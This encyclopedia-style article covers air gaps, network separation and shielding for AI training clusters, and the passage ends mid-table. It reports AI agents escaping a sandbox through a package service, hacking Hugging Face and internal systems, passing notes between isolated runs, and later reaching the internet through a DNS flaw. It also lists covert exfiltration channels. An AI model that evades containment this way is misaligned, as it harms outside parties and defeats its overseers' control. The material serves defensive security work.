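# Air gaps and electromagnetic shielding for AI training and inference clusters

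## What an air gap is and why it is proposed for AI clusters

An air gap is the absence of any network path, wired or wireless, between a computer system and outside networks. Armies and intelligence agencies have used air gaps to protect their most secret computers for decades. Security researchers now propose similar isolation for the machines that train and run the most advanced AI models. In October 2026, more than 400 scientists asked in an open letter for this isolation to be the default, as dpa-AFX reported in *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*.

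The term "air gap" has a strict sense and a looser one. In the strict sense, given in Synac's glossary entry *air gap*, the two systems have no physical connection and no data passes between them automatically. Data can still cross, but slowly, because a person has to copy it to a disk and carry it over. IBM's *What is an air gap?* also lists "logical" and "cloud" air gaps, and rates both as less secure than the physical kind. In a logical air gap, the cable stays in place and software settings block its use. dpa-AFX also used the looser sense when explaining what the scientists wanted, writing of isolating a system "physically or logically". A company could therefore announce an air gap when only a firewall rule separates the systems.

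### What the cluster does and what it holds

A cluster is a large number of AI accelerators (graphics processors, or GPUs, and similar chips) joined into one machine by fast internal links. An air gap keeps those internal links and removes the ones that lead outside.

The cluster first trains a model by feeding it huge amounts of text and other data and adjusting its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, to improve its predictions. It periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the training state from which the run can restart after a fault. Developers then put most models through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the cluster adjusts the weights further to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Inference is the use of the model after training, when the chips use the weights to compute answers to questions.

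These jobs differ in how much they need a network. Training on a fixed body of text can run from local disks. Reinforcement learning gives the model tasks, many of which need software packages or web pages. OpenAI gave its models a command line, a browser and a way to install software for this work, according to its August 2026 technical incident report. Inference for paying customers needs a constant connection to them. The research organisation RAND took that as a premise in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), its study of how to protect frontier models (the most capable of their day) from theft, and noted that constant online access limits how far a company can isolate a commercial model.

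RAND concentrated on the weights because they are the product of so much money and work. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights can skip all of that and needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may themselves reveal, and enough computing power for inference, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). These are 2024 prices, but later ones seem unlikely to make theft less attractive. A checkpoint is just as useful to a thief, and RAND's list of ways to steal a model includes going after a less secure copy.

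### Three dangers and the flows behind them

Security researchers have studied theft of the weights more closely than any other danger. Preventing it means blocking a large outward flow of data, since the weights of a frontier model already took up terabytes in 2024. Two terabytes take about four and a half hours to copy over a link of one gigabit per second, and about six months at one megabit per second, so a cap on outgoing speed gives guards time to notice a theft even where the operator cannot cut the link. The guards have to watch for it, though, because a thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, and as SecurityWeek pointed out, the owner might never find out.

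An outsider may prefer to damage the model rather than steal it. SecurityWeek gives the example of a model in a factory, where someone who alters its weights could disrupt production. A saboteur could also corrupt the training data or tamper with the software that the cluster installs. Blocking outgoing traffic does not stop these attacks, because they come from outside. An air gap offers only limited protection against them, because a training cluster without a network still has to take in data and software by some other route, which the saboteur can try to use.

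The remaining danger comes from inside the cluster. A model running as an agent, with tools and the freedom to take many steps without a person's approval, can break into other people's computers by sending them requests. The speed cap that would delay a thief for months barely affects such an attack, because the messages are short and a password fits in a few dozen bytes. Blocking replies would cripple most attacks, since ordinary internet connections depend on acknowledgements from the receiving computer, but the model could still send data out without them. A defender worried about this has to block all outgoing data, including small messages.

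No one-way barrier deals with all of these threats. A data diode, for example, is a device that physically permits data to flow in only one direction. If it points inwards, the cluster can receive training data but nothing can leave by that link, which helps against theft and a straying model but not against poisoned data. If it points outwards, it blocks sabotage over that link but gives a thief a way to take data out. A full air gap closes both directions. Operators still need to bring data in and take results out, so they must reopen each direction in some controlled way, and this is where most of the engineering difficulty lies.

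### Degrees of separation

Several different arrangements are called isolation. The least strict is a firewall that drops any traffic not bound for an address on an approved list. The cluster is still physically connected to the internet, so its safety depends on whether the list is right and, as is easier to overlook, on what the listed machines do with the traffic they receive.

A software sandbox works on a smaller scale, as an isolated virtual computer that runs a model's commands and limits what they can access. One physical machine may run many sandboxes, each separated from the machine by software that may have flaws. Developers usually combine sandboxes with a firewall, because a sandbox without network rules would restrict the model's access to files but not to the internet.

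In offline training, the model cannot reach the live internet, though the cluster may keep managed connections for its engineers, for monitoring or for copying checkpoints. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that its frontier models now train this way (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). The models browse saved web pages instead, according to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). A store of saved pages cannot forward requests to live sites. OpenAI's earlier service, WebCache, could reach live sites under central controls, and in May 2026 agents used it to write files to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Offline training protects the outside world from the model, but it does little to stop a thief who comes in over the engineers' connection.

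A full air gap removes the managed connections as well. Staff must work on site, and data travels on removable media, usually USB drives according to TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)*. A cluster that receives data through a data diode fails Synac's strict test because the transfer is automatic, even though nothing can come back over the link.

A cluster has a full air gap if no chain of connections, however long, links a machine inside it to a machine outside. A rule that forbids only a direct connection to the internet falls short of this because it still allows indirect connections through other machines.

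Even a cluster with no lines to the outside gives off radio waves and other signals while it runs, and someone nearby with the right receiver may be able to recover information from them. TEMPEST is the US government's name for its standards against such leaks. The most complete arrangement therefore puts the air-gapped cluster inside a Faraday cage, a continuous conductive enclosure that weakens electromagnetic fields passing in or out. The cage also weakens the signal of any radio transmitter smuggled inside.

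### A sandbox with one way out: the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. The models worked as agents in sandboxes, with some of their usual safeguards switched off to show their full ability. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called this environment "highly isolated", with the one exception that the agents could install software packages through a service hosted on OpenAI's own network.

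That service had internet access so that it could download packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents found flaws in the service and made it send other requests on their behalf. The sandbox had no direct connection to the internet, but it could reach the internet through the package service.

The technical report describes an agent that had already gained control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. On 9 July it tried to reach the internet, and OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. The firewall was still working, but the agent then got out through the package service, which ran on a machine that the firewall's rules allowed.

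Once outside, agents looked for answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, ran code on 41 of the workers that serve its datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company connected it to the intrusion a day later.

Agents in training runs had already been using the same service since mid-May to swap notes between runs that OpenAI meant to keep apart, and by 26 May they had reached the internet through it. In early July their activity took the service down. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. By the next day agents were on the internet again, through a different flaw. This seems to me the best argument in the episode for removing connections instead of guarding them, because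 patches fix only known flaws and leave the connection exposed to any others.

OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to independently analyze only the events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public account of May and June comes mainly from OpenAI itself.

A real air gap would almost certainly have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the package service would have been inside the gap, with packages that staff had carried in and no connection to outside networks. An air gap would have protected OpenAI much less. From 13 to 19 July, agents also attacked the company's internal systems and gained administrator access to a research cluster. Much of that could have happened behind an air gap, and the message board could have existed there too.

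OpenAI has since barred high-risk workloads from "direct or transitive" internet access, where "transitive" means through another machine. On paper, this rule covers the longer chains, but it does not create an air gap because the research clusters keep their approved connections. An earlier OpenAI list of six security measures, which The Decoder reported, went further by including the ability to run AI systems offline, away from untrusted networks.

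### RAND's security levels

How much isolation a cluster needs depends on who is likely to attack it. The terms usually used to describe this come from a 2024 RAND study. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, listed 38 ways to steal model weights, and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. They then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacks that a system at each level can probably withstand.

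| Level | Attacks it should withstand | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attempts by professionals | Professional individuals, and capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
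| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | The most capable states, when they commit their full resources |

SL5 differs from SL4 mainly in how much effort the attacker makes. RAND's SL4 attackers can mount SL4 operations more than 100 times a year. Even the most advanced states rarely attempt SL5 operations, for which a dedicated team may tailor its research to a single target. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which turns SL5 into a design for data centres, describes such attackers as having state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of anything public. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* (Institute for Security and Technology) adds that SL5 has to cover physical security, insiders and the supply chain as well as computer networks. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of the RAND study, expects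 AI models to strengthen adversaries with fewer resources, which could increase the number of dangerous attackers, and calls for a national effort to reach SL5.

RAND's security levels add isolation in steps. SL3 calls for keeping the weights on dedicated devices, behind software interfaces that make copying hard. SL4 adds isolated storage for the weights, a hardware-enforced limit on output speed, a ban on other devices near the equipment, and protection against the simplest TEMPEST attacks. RAND offered these lists as benchmarks to adapt and said explicitly that they were not a compliance regime.

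The scale measures only protection against theft. RAND left out attacks on a model's integrity, such as poisoned training data, and did not include the model itself in its list of attackers. A company could therefore meet RAND's definition of SL5 without showing that it could contain the agents of July 2026. Besides the weights, a thief might want the know-how behind the models, which is held in code, documents and people's heads. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to this know-how, but an air gap cannot stop a person from passing some of it on in a short conversation.

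RAND's list of 38 attacks also includes gaining access to air-gapped networks and intercepting stray emissions, so RAND did not treat an air gap as complete protection. The added benefit of shielding is less certain. The experts largely agreed about ordinary network attacks, which an air gap addresses, but side-channel attacks, which include intercepting stray emissions, were among the topics they disagreed about most.

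## Separating the network of a training cluster

Disconnecting a training cluster begins with a list of everything that crosses its boundary, because one overlooked connection can keep the whole cluster online. Training data and user requests are obvious entries, but a data centre also relies constantly on small services that few people think of as connections, such as the servers that check passwords and set the clocks.

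According to MPost's *OpenAI Unveils Research Infrastructure Architecture For Secure Training Of Advanced AI Models* (2024), OpenAI's 2024 research cluster relied on Azure Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud service for checking who is logging in, along with key-management services and an automated pipeline for testing and installing code. TrueFoundry's *Air Gapped AI*, a software vendor's guide, lists package registries (servers that hand out software components), collection points for usage data, and identity providers among the services an ordinary company usually relies on. After disconnection, each of these services needs a substitute inside the boundary.

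| Connection | What it carries | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Text, images, web pages | Copies on local disks, which staff bring in after screening |
| Code and packages | The developer's own programs, outside components, updates | Programmers working inside, and a local copy of the package registries |
| Remote administration | Engineers' logins and commands | Terminals inside the secured area |
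| Login and key services | Passwords, permissions, cryptographic keys | A local directory and key store |
| Monitoring | Metrics, logs, alerts | Local servers, with staff to watch them |
| Vendor support | Fault reports, remote repair, new firmware | Escorted technicians, spare parts, updates on physical media |
| Names, addresses and clocks | Lookups and time signals | Local servers and a reference clock |
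| Licence and chip checks | Proof that software is paid for and hardware is genuine | Licence files and offline verification |
| Links to other sites | Checkpoints, research data, messages | Encrypted lines, or encrypted disks that a courier carries |
| User traffic | Questions and answers | Terminals inside for employees; nothing equivalent for the public |

The list of software packages has to be complete before work starts, because a program inside the air gap cannot fetch a missing component mid-run. Shakudo, another vendor, has staff download every component in a connected environment, compute a checksum for each (a short fingerprint that reveals any later change to the file), verify signatures where these exist, and carry the files in on approved media. TrueFoundry says updates are usually monthly to quarterly. That pace may suit a bank's chatbot, but AI researchers change their own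 code constantly, so the programmers have to work inside the gap too.

Vendors support several degrees of isolation. Cisco's *Modern Air-Gapped Mission-Critical Networks* lists three versions of its diagnostic software: an online service, a "tethered" version that connects to the outside only for updates, and a fully air-gapped one. The tethered version's update connection could still be an escape route. The agents of July 2026 escaped through OpenAI's package service, which was also a connection for fetching software. Some chips also depend on an outside connection. They can prove to a remote party that they are genuine and running the expected software, but the proof normally goes through the chip maker's online service. Fortanix, which sells security software, warns that this fails behind an air gap unless the designers have provided for offline checks.

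Cisco also keeps the servers that assign network addresses, look up names and set clocks on site. Clocks are easy to handle locally because the machines mainly have to agree with one another. Name lookup is riskier. When a program asks for a web address, a DNS server translates the name into a number, and if it doesn't know the name, it asks other DNS servers further out. These queries could carry short messages out of a cluster even if every other connection were blocked.

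According to a company statement quoted by ETV Bharat, OpenAI had already cut its frontier models off from the live internet when one of them reached it by exploiting a DNS misconfiguration on 20 September 2026. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the model reached another company's chatbot. OpenAI paused frontier training until 1 October.

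*Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October 2026, describes how the company had its strongest models attack the network boundary of its clusters. OpenAI had already cut back the connections out of the clusters but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication (checking logins). The models found flaws in "almost every one of these services", Business Standard quotes OpenAI as saying, and the flaws gave them limited forms of internet access. OpenAI said they found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors. It has since patched the software and tightened the network rules.

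All three of those services have local substitutes. OpenAI still considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing need outside connections, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. The obstacle may be the work of moving the services more than a lack of replacements, though vendors' promises to banks and ministries may not hold for a cluster of that size.

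### How much each kind of work needs the outside

Pre-training, the long first phase of training on a fixed body of data, is the easiest work to isolate. It needs only local disks and the supporting services, which can all run locally. The model has no tools at this stage and runs no code of its own.

Reinforcement learning is harder to isolate because the tasks keep changing. An anonymous security engineer at OpenAI wrote on X in September 2026 that training needs many different resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build, alter and test the environments in which models are trained. Almost all his posts drew five to ten comments telling the company to just unplug the models, which he took as a sign that the public knew little about the work.

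A month later OpenAI announced an "offline world" close to what the commenters had asked for. It contains simulated sites as well as saved pages. Saved pages are enough for reading, but training a model to book a flight requires a site that reacts to clicks. The developer's own staff have to build such sites and keep them up to date, and this work replaces much of the dependence on the internet.

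OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and "most evaluation", Campbell reports, which leaves some tests that need it. These probably include tests of how a model handles real, changing websites, and any test by outside experts who connect from their own offices. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has also disabled live web access for its internal evaluations, according to TechCentral.ie.

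Internal use, in which employees give a model practical work, depends most on outside connections because the work involves e-mail, shared documents and outside software. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company relies heavily during research on monitoring and containment, including sandboxes, virtual machines and network perimeters that "cut the entire cluster off from the internet". As models gain broader access in deployment, it relies more on alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and system-level controls. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that before the July incident, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and frontier reinforcement learning because both could combine capable models with tools, sensitive systems and network access.

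A developer could therefore isolate pre-training first with little disruption to the work, but the benefit would be small for containing agents, because a model in pre-training cannot act on anything. The benefit would be larger against theft, because the checkpoints already contain the weights. OpenAI's first response to the July incident is consistent with this reasoning. It paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code.

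### The SL5 Network and its zones

OpenAI has been removing connections from clusters already in use. In the SL5 Standard, Thiergart and colleagues instead start with no outside connections and move the work inside the cluster. They assume a developer close to automating its own AI research, for whom a model's value comes increasingly from internal research and less from paying customers. Such a developer can serve the public with less sensitive models on other machines, so the isolated cluster doesn't need a connection to customers, the one entry on the list without a substitute.

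The outer layer of the design is the SL5 Network, where employees develop, train and use models. It has no connection to outside networks, and the public cannot reach any of its machines. The network can extend to other data centres and to offices in cities such as San Francisco, so researchers do not have to live near the data centre.

All of the SL5 Network's hardware and terminals are in Red Zones, which the developer builds to ICD 705, the US intelligence directive on facilities for highly classified information. Any machine with a network path to protected information must be in a Red Zone. Red Zones may not contain wireless devices, and incoming data must stay in a physically separate staging area until it passes screening. A Black Zone is an area with no network path to protected information, and it may be in the same building. A receptionist's computer with ordinary internet access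 can be a few metres from the cluster if no cable or radio link connects them, but an engineer would not be allowed to plug it into the SL5 Network, even to view one graph.

Within the SL5 Network, the Weight Enclaves hold the machines that need to read protected weights directly for training, inference, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) or mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings). Everything else stays outside. Each enclave occupies a single site, no network line runs directly between enclaves, and hardware limits how fast data can leave.

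Thiergart and colleagues use the term loosely when they call the enclaves "air-gapped subnetworks". Researchers elsewhere on the SL5 Network can send questions to the models in an enclave and install code there, which requires a network path. Each enclave relies on a guarded interface and a speed cap for isolation. The air gap surrounds the SL5 Network as a whole.

The enclaves run only approved code. Developers test and cryptographically sign each program, and the accelerators check the signatures before executing anything, including the small routines that make up a computation. The rules also forbid interactive coding inside an enclave, which would affect the daily work of the many researchers who try out ideas a few lines at a time.

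An attacker may be able to misuse code even if it is signed and approved. Someone who controls the host, the ordinary computer that feeds the accelerators, could copy data out by calling harmless routines in an unapproved order. Thiergart and colleagues suggest two defences against this "composition attack". Firmware in the accelerator could accept routines only in an approved sequence, or engineers could merge many routines into larger blocks and verify each block as a whole. They report that current chips lack such defences. Nvidia's Blackwell chips also rely on a secure area in the host's processor to protect memory and check code, whereas the SL5 design requires the accelerator to protect itself even from the host. Chip makers need years to add such features, so a developer who wants them by 2028 has to request them early.

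A model that does research writes a lot of code, probably more than people could review and sign. The design therefore runs the model inside an enclave with its weights, and runs its experiments elsewhere on the SL5 Network, on confined physical or virtual machines with few privileges. This prevents code that no person has fully reviewed from executing beside the weights. To limit the data leaving the enclave, the model could send out only a high-level plan, which a less capable model outside would carry out.

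This works best for experiments on small models or on data. An experiment that changes the protected model needs direct access to the weights, so it must go through testing and signing. Agents that broke out of a confined machine would reach the SL5 Network but not the internet, which is a great improvement on what happened in July 2026. They could still tamper with other people's research or pass messages between experiments, as OpenAI's agents did. Thiergart and colleagues include such misbehaving models among the threats and expect many of the defences against states to help against them, but leave specific measures to later revisions.

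### One air gap across several buildings

An air-gapped network can span more than one building. A network is air-gapped if no chain of connections leads from a machine inside it to a machine outside, so two sites joined by a private cable can form a single isolated network. But the cable crosses ground that the developer does not control, and over long distances it will often belong to a telecommunications company and end in that company's equipment.

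Encryption is supposed to make it safe to connect sites over a telecommunications company's line. An inline network encryptor at the edge of each site encrypts everything going out and accepts only traffic from its partner at the other end. The company carries the encrypted data but cannot read it or insert commands. A machine inside a site cannot use the line to reach a website either, because the encryptor sends everything to the partner site.

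Thiergart and colleagues require at least two encryptors from different suppliers, connected in series, at each end of such a link. They take the idea from the US National Security Agency's (NSA's) "Rule of Two". The first device encrypts the data, the second encrypts the result, and the matching pair at the far end removes the two layers in reverse order. An eavesdropper who knows a flaw in one product must still break the other's encryption. An agent attacking from inside would have to take over the first device before it could start on the second.

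The protection depends on the two devices failing for different reasons. Thiergart and colleagues define different suppliers as different manufacturers, but two manufacturers may still use the same chip or cryptographic library, and a single flaw in it could open both layers. The devices must also pass FIPS 140-3, the US government's test for cryptographic equipment, at Level 3 or higher. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether Level 3 is enough against the attackers they have in mind, whom they describe as the equivalent of a thousand experts working for years with up to a billion dollars. A developer with government help might obtain NSA-certified "Type 1" encryptors, which meet a higher standard.

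Traffic from a Weight Enclave that leaves a Red Zone must also travel in a protected distribution system, a hardened conduit with alarms that detect tampering, even though the data is already encrypted. US rules for classified facilities require such conduits only for unencrypted traffic. An operator can lay one between neighbouring buildings, but laying one from Iowa to San Francisco would be impractical.

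Whether such a network counts as "air-gapped" therefore depends on the definition. It doesn't meet the strict one in Synac's glossary, because a line leaves the building and carries data all day. It meets the looser one only if the encryptors work. Unlike a firewall, an encryptor lets no traffic through to outside machines, so the arrangement is much stronger than OpenAI's filtered connections. It is still weaker than having no cable, because a flaw in an encryptor or a stolen key would leave the private line no more secure than an ordinary one.

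Encryption does not protect against compromised people or machines at the other end. Someone who breaks into the San Francisco office is on the SL5 Network, where the enclave's interface is the only remaining barrier to the weights. Every office on the network therefore has to meet the same requirements as the data centre, and each one adds another place to attack.

Thiergart and colleagues list among their main open questions whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a state, even with several encryptors in series. If not, operators will have to move large amounts of data between sites on encrypted disks, and training one model across several sites may become impractical.

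### The management network

Large data centres usually have a second network that is easy to overlook when planning to disconnect a cluster. Most servers contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the main circuit board that lets staff restart, inspect or repair the machine remotely. SecurityWeek explains that the BMC runs independently of the operating system and works even when the server is shut down, as long as the machine has power. Its built-in software can access everything in the server. Operators often connect these controllers to an "out-of-band" management network, which is separate from the main network and can be used for repairs when the main network fails.

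An intruder on the management network could control the servers without touching the main network. Neal Ziring, technical director of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, warned that organisations frequently overlook defences for the servers' management controllers, and that an attacker could use them to control a critical server while bypassing the usual security tools. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, lists management networks, main networks and covert channels as routes for stealing model weights from a data centre.

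The speed of the management network matters a great deal to such a thief. Many controllers have a gigabit port, which is fast enough in principle to copy out a frontier model's weights in hours. Lantronix's *NSA, CISA Recommend Out of Band Network Management for Greater Network Cybersecurity* recommends the vendor's own alternative, a console server that reaches each device only through a serial cable. At a common serial speed of 115,200 bits per second, copying two terabytes would take more than four years. An attacker could still send a destructive command over the serial cable.

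Supermicro's *Security Best Practices for managing servers with BMC features enabled in Datacenters* explains that the baseboard management controller (BMC) in most of the company's servers can use either its own port or a shared local network. In the shared arrangement, a technician will find no separate management cable, but the controller is still reachable from the ordinary network.

Networks with separate cables can still be connected through a shared service. NSA's *Performing Out-of-Band Network Management* (2020) warns against sharing services such as authentication between the management and operational networks, because the shared server becomes a "hop point" from one to the other. An attacker who takes over a shared login server can reuse stolen credentials to move between the networks. OpenAI's package service was a similar hop point.

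Vendors' advice on management networks can be inconsistent. Cisco's *Out of band best practices* says these networks should be air-gapped, yet it recommends equipment that includes VPN gateways, which give staff an encrypted way in from outside. That may be sensible for a telecommunications company with thousands of remote sites. But in an AI cluster meant to have no outside connections, a VPN gateway on the management network would undo the air gap, even if the developer had carefully isolated the main network.

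Thiergart and colleagues do not discuss the management network specifically, but their general rules cover it, since they prohibit all external connections and require every machine with a path to protected information to be in a Red Zone. The greater risk in their design is a management network that serves both a Weight Enclave and the rest of the SL5 Network, because it could be used to bypass the enclave's guarded interface and speed cap. The natural remedy is a separate management network for each enclave, with its own login server and with terminals inside the enclave's walls. Accelerators that keep the host out of their memory would limit the damage from a hijacked controller, but current chips only partly provide this protection.

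### How settled the design is

The SL5 Standard is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, dated March 2026. The SL5 Task Force, which produced it, wants developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029 and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. To keep that option open, the draft concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. In *Security*, a talk given about a year earlier, Thiergart (2025) described a group of around 40 people. By the time of the draft, the technical side alone had 100 people, including security engineers from the leading AI developers.

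The acknowledgements name senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, but they include a note that this does not imply endorsement of everything in the document, so helping to write the standard does not commit either company to building to it. The draft also covers only part of what SL5 would need. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security measures, and plan to add the rest from existing rules for classified systems.

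Thiergart and colleagues leave several questions about the network open. They have yet to set the speed cap for the enclaves, which depends on the size of the model and how long a thief would be willing to wait. They also ask how to provide backup for encryptors that "fail closed", meaning that a faulty device blocks all traffic. This is safe, but it could cut a data centre off from its researchers. They have not decided whether an enclave needs its own building, its own room or only its own rack, or how far neighbouring Red Zones may share power and cooling.

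The developer's own chief security officer or site security manager would certify the finished facility, whereas a government authority certifies comparable government facilities. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether self-certification would give any meaningful assurance.

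## Information that leaves without a network cable

A disconnected cluster still gives off sound, heat, light and radio waves, and it draws current from the power line. All of these vary with the work the machines are doing.

The leakage can be accidental or deliberate. *Covert Channel Communication as an Emerging Security Threat in 2.5D/3D Integrated Systems* uses "side channel" for information that escapes as a side effect of how a device works, and "covert channel" for communication between a sender and a receiver that are not authorised to exchange data. An eavesdropper on a side channel needs no help from inside the cluster but can collect only what the equipment emits. A covert channel needs a program inside the cluster to send the data, and that program can select the most valuable information.

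### Accidental leakage

Intelligence agencies knew long before the public did that computer screens leak information through stray radio waves. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey of physical channels by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recounts how Wim van Eck showed publicly in 1985 that a receiver in a van could pick up these waves and reconstruct the picture on the screen. In 2013, a group that included the cryptographer Adi Shamir worked out how to steal encryption keys by listening to a computer's processor.

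Model weights are harder to extract than encryption keys. A key is short, and a computer may use the same one many times, which gives an eavesdropper many chances to measure it. A frontier model has billions or trillions of weights. *Kraken* (2026) reports what may be the first "far-field" radio leakage, meaning leakage detectable beyond the chip's immediate surroundings, from a graphics card running a large language model. The card was an Nvidia RTX 4090, a consumer desktop card. Detecting a signal is much easier than recovering a trillion weights from it, and *Kraken* acknowledges that the size of modern models makes extraction hard, though it adds that a thief may not need all the weights. The subtitle of *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) calls extracting weights by measuring power consumption "harder than you think".

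A model's input and output text is far smaller than its weights, so it is probably easier to intercept. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) deals with recovering users' prompts and models' answers from edge devices, which are small machines that run a model close to the user. In a large cluster, thousands of chips work side by side and many requests share each chip, which should make one conversation harder to pick out.

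### Deliberate signalling and the receiver it needs

Most of the research on deliberate signalling comes from university laboratories, especially Mordechai Guri's at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. *A Survey on Air-Gap Attacks* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2023) lists the assumptions behind these attacks: the attacker has already infected a computer inside the isolated network, a receiver is within range, and nothing interferes with the signal.

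Getting malicious software onto an air-gapped machine is a large obstacle to attacking an ordinary company. An AI cluster that runs agents doesn't have this protection, because an agent that can execute code is already inside.

The attacker still needs a receiver nearby, such as a dishonest visitor's phone on the other side of a wall or an infected office computer with an internet connection. The receptionist's computer in the SL5 design might be close enough, but somebody would first have to infect it and set it to listen. The agent could not do that itself over most of these channels, because they carry data in only one direction. An agent acting alone would have no receiver, so these channels are much more useful to a spy who has placed both the sender and the receiver.

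*Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024) describes real attacks on air-gapped networks, which relied mainly on USB drives and insiders. It cites the security company ESET, which counted more than 17 families of malware built to attack such networks, and the examples the paper describes in detail travelled on USB drives. A spy who can get a USB drive in and out has little use for the physical channels, which are slower and less reliable. Those channels become more attractive if the operator has banned USB drives and searches everyone who leaves.

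### How much a channel can carry

The Shannon–Hartley theorem sets an upper limit on how much data any of these channels can carry:

C = B log₂(1 + SNR)

C is the channel's capacity, the most bits per second that can get through without errors. B is the bandwidth, the width in hertz of the frequency range the signal can use, which determines how quickly the signal can change. SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the signal's power at the receiver divided by the power of the background noise. The base-2 logarithm converts the number of signal levels a receiver can tell apart into bits.

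MIRI gives the example of a power cable with 10,000 hertz of available bandwidth. If the signal is as strong as the noise, the capacity is 10,000 bits per second. If the signal is 100 times as strong as the noise, the capacity is about 66,600 bits per second. Increasing the signal's power a hundredfold therefore raises the capacity less than sevenfold, whereas doubling the bandwidth at the same signal-to-noise ratio doubles it.

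Slow physical processes carry little data because their bandwidth is tiny. If a computer's temperature can rise and fall once every six minutes, the bandwidth is about 0.003 hertz. With a signal 15 times as strong as the noise, the Shannon-Hartley formula gives a rate of at most roughly 40 bits an hour. Making the signal a thousand times stronger would raise that only to about 140.

Metal shielding also limits how quickly a magnetic channel can carry data. Low-frequency magnetic fields pass through metal that stops radio waves, so some of these channels work even from inside a Faraday cage. But MIRI cites measurements in which a centimetre of copper had almost no effect below 200 hertz and blocked the field completely by 100,000 hertz, so a sender behind such a shield would be confined to low frequencies, where there is little bandwidth.

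A defender can also reduce the SNR by weakening the signal with enclosures and filters or by adding noise with a jammer. Radio needs this most because its bandwidth is so large. MIRI calculates that limiting a radio channel one gigahertz wide to 1,000 bits per second requires keeping the signal 62 decibels below the noise, or at less than a millionth of the noise's power.

### What researchers have measured with ordinary hardware

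The table below covers unmodified computers, with no added transmitter. Most of the figures come from MIRI and from Park and colleagues. Park and colleagues give the time needed to send 256 bits, which can be converted to a rate. The result for speakers and microphones comes from the review of earlier work in *PowerHammer* (2018).

| Medium | Rate | Distance | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, fastest result | 300,000 bit/s | Point-blank | Metal enclosure |
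| Radio, same method | 100,000 bit/s | Through 15 cm of concrete | Metal enclosure |
| Radio, FM signals | Over 256 bit/s | 1–7 m | Metal enclosure |
| Power line | About 1–1,000 bit/s | Along the cable | Power filters |
| Magnetic field | 40 bit/s | 1.5 m | Keeping receivers away; a Faraday cage does not stop it |
| Light from a disk indicator | 3–26 bit/s | About 30 m | Blocking the line of sight |
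| Sound, speaker to microphone | 20 bit/s | 19 m | Removing speakers and microphones |
| Fan noise | 0.1–0.3 bit/s | About 8 m | Soundproofing |
| Vibration | Under 0.5 bit/s | About 2 m | Vibration damping |
| Heat | 1–8 bits per hour | Up to 40 cm | Moving the machines apart |

The two radio figures at the top of the table come from an attack called BitJabber. Every other rate in the table is about 1,000 bits per second or less. BitJabber's range was more than eight metres when the computer had a glass case, but only about three metres when it had a standard metal one.

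The range for power lines is wide because MIRI gives 1,000 bits per second, while the times reported by Park and colleagues work out to less than ten. Most of the other figures are probably too high as well. Park and colleagues warn that real transmissions are often considerably slower than the published maximum, because the sender has to avoid notice and the receiver needs a suitable spot. They say sending data can take from minutes to days.

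Some of these channels would not exist in a well-run facility. Ultrasonic communication generally needs speakers and microphones, and *PowerHammer* notes that computers with both are less common at secure sites. A rack server needs neither, but fans and power supplies are harder to do without. A site can also monitor for suspicious signals, but Guri reports that this produces many false alarms because ordinary computers and screens also give off stray emissions.

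### What planted devices add

Much higher rates are possible if someone has hidden a purpose-built transmitter in the equipment and a matching receiver nearby. The next table gives the results MIRI collected for such hardware.

| Medium | Rate | Distance | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound through steel | 17.4 million bit/s | 63.5 mm | Air between racks, vibration isolation |
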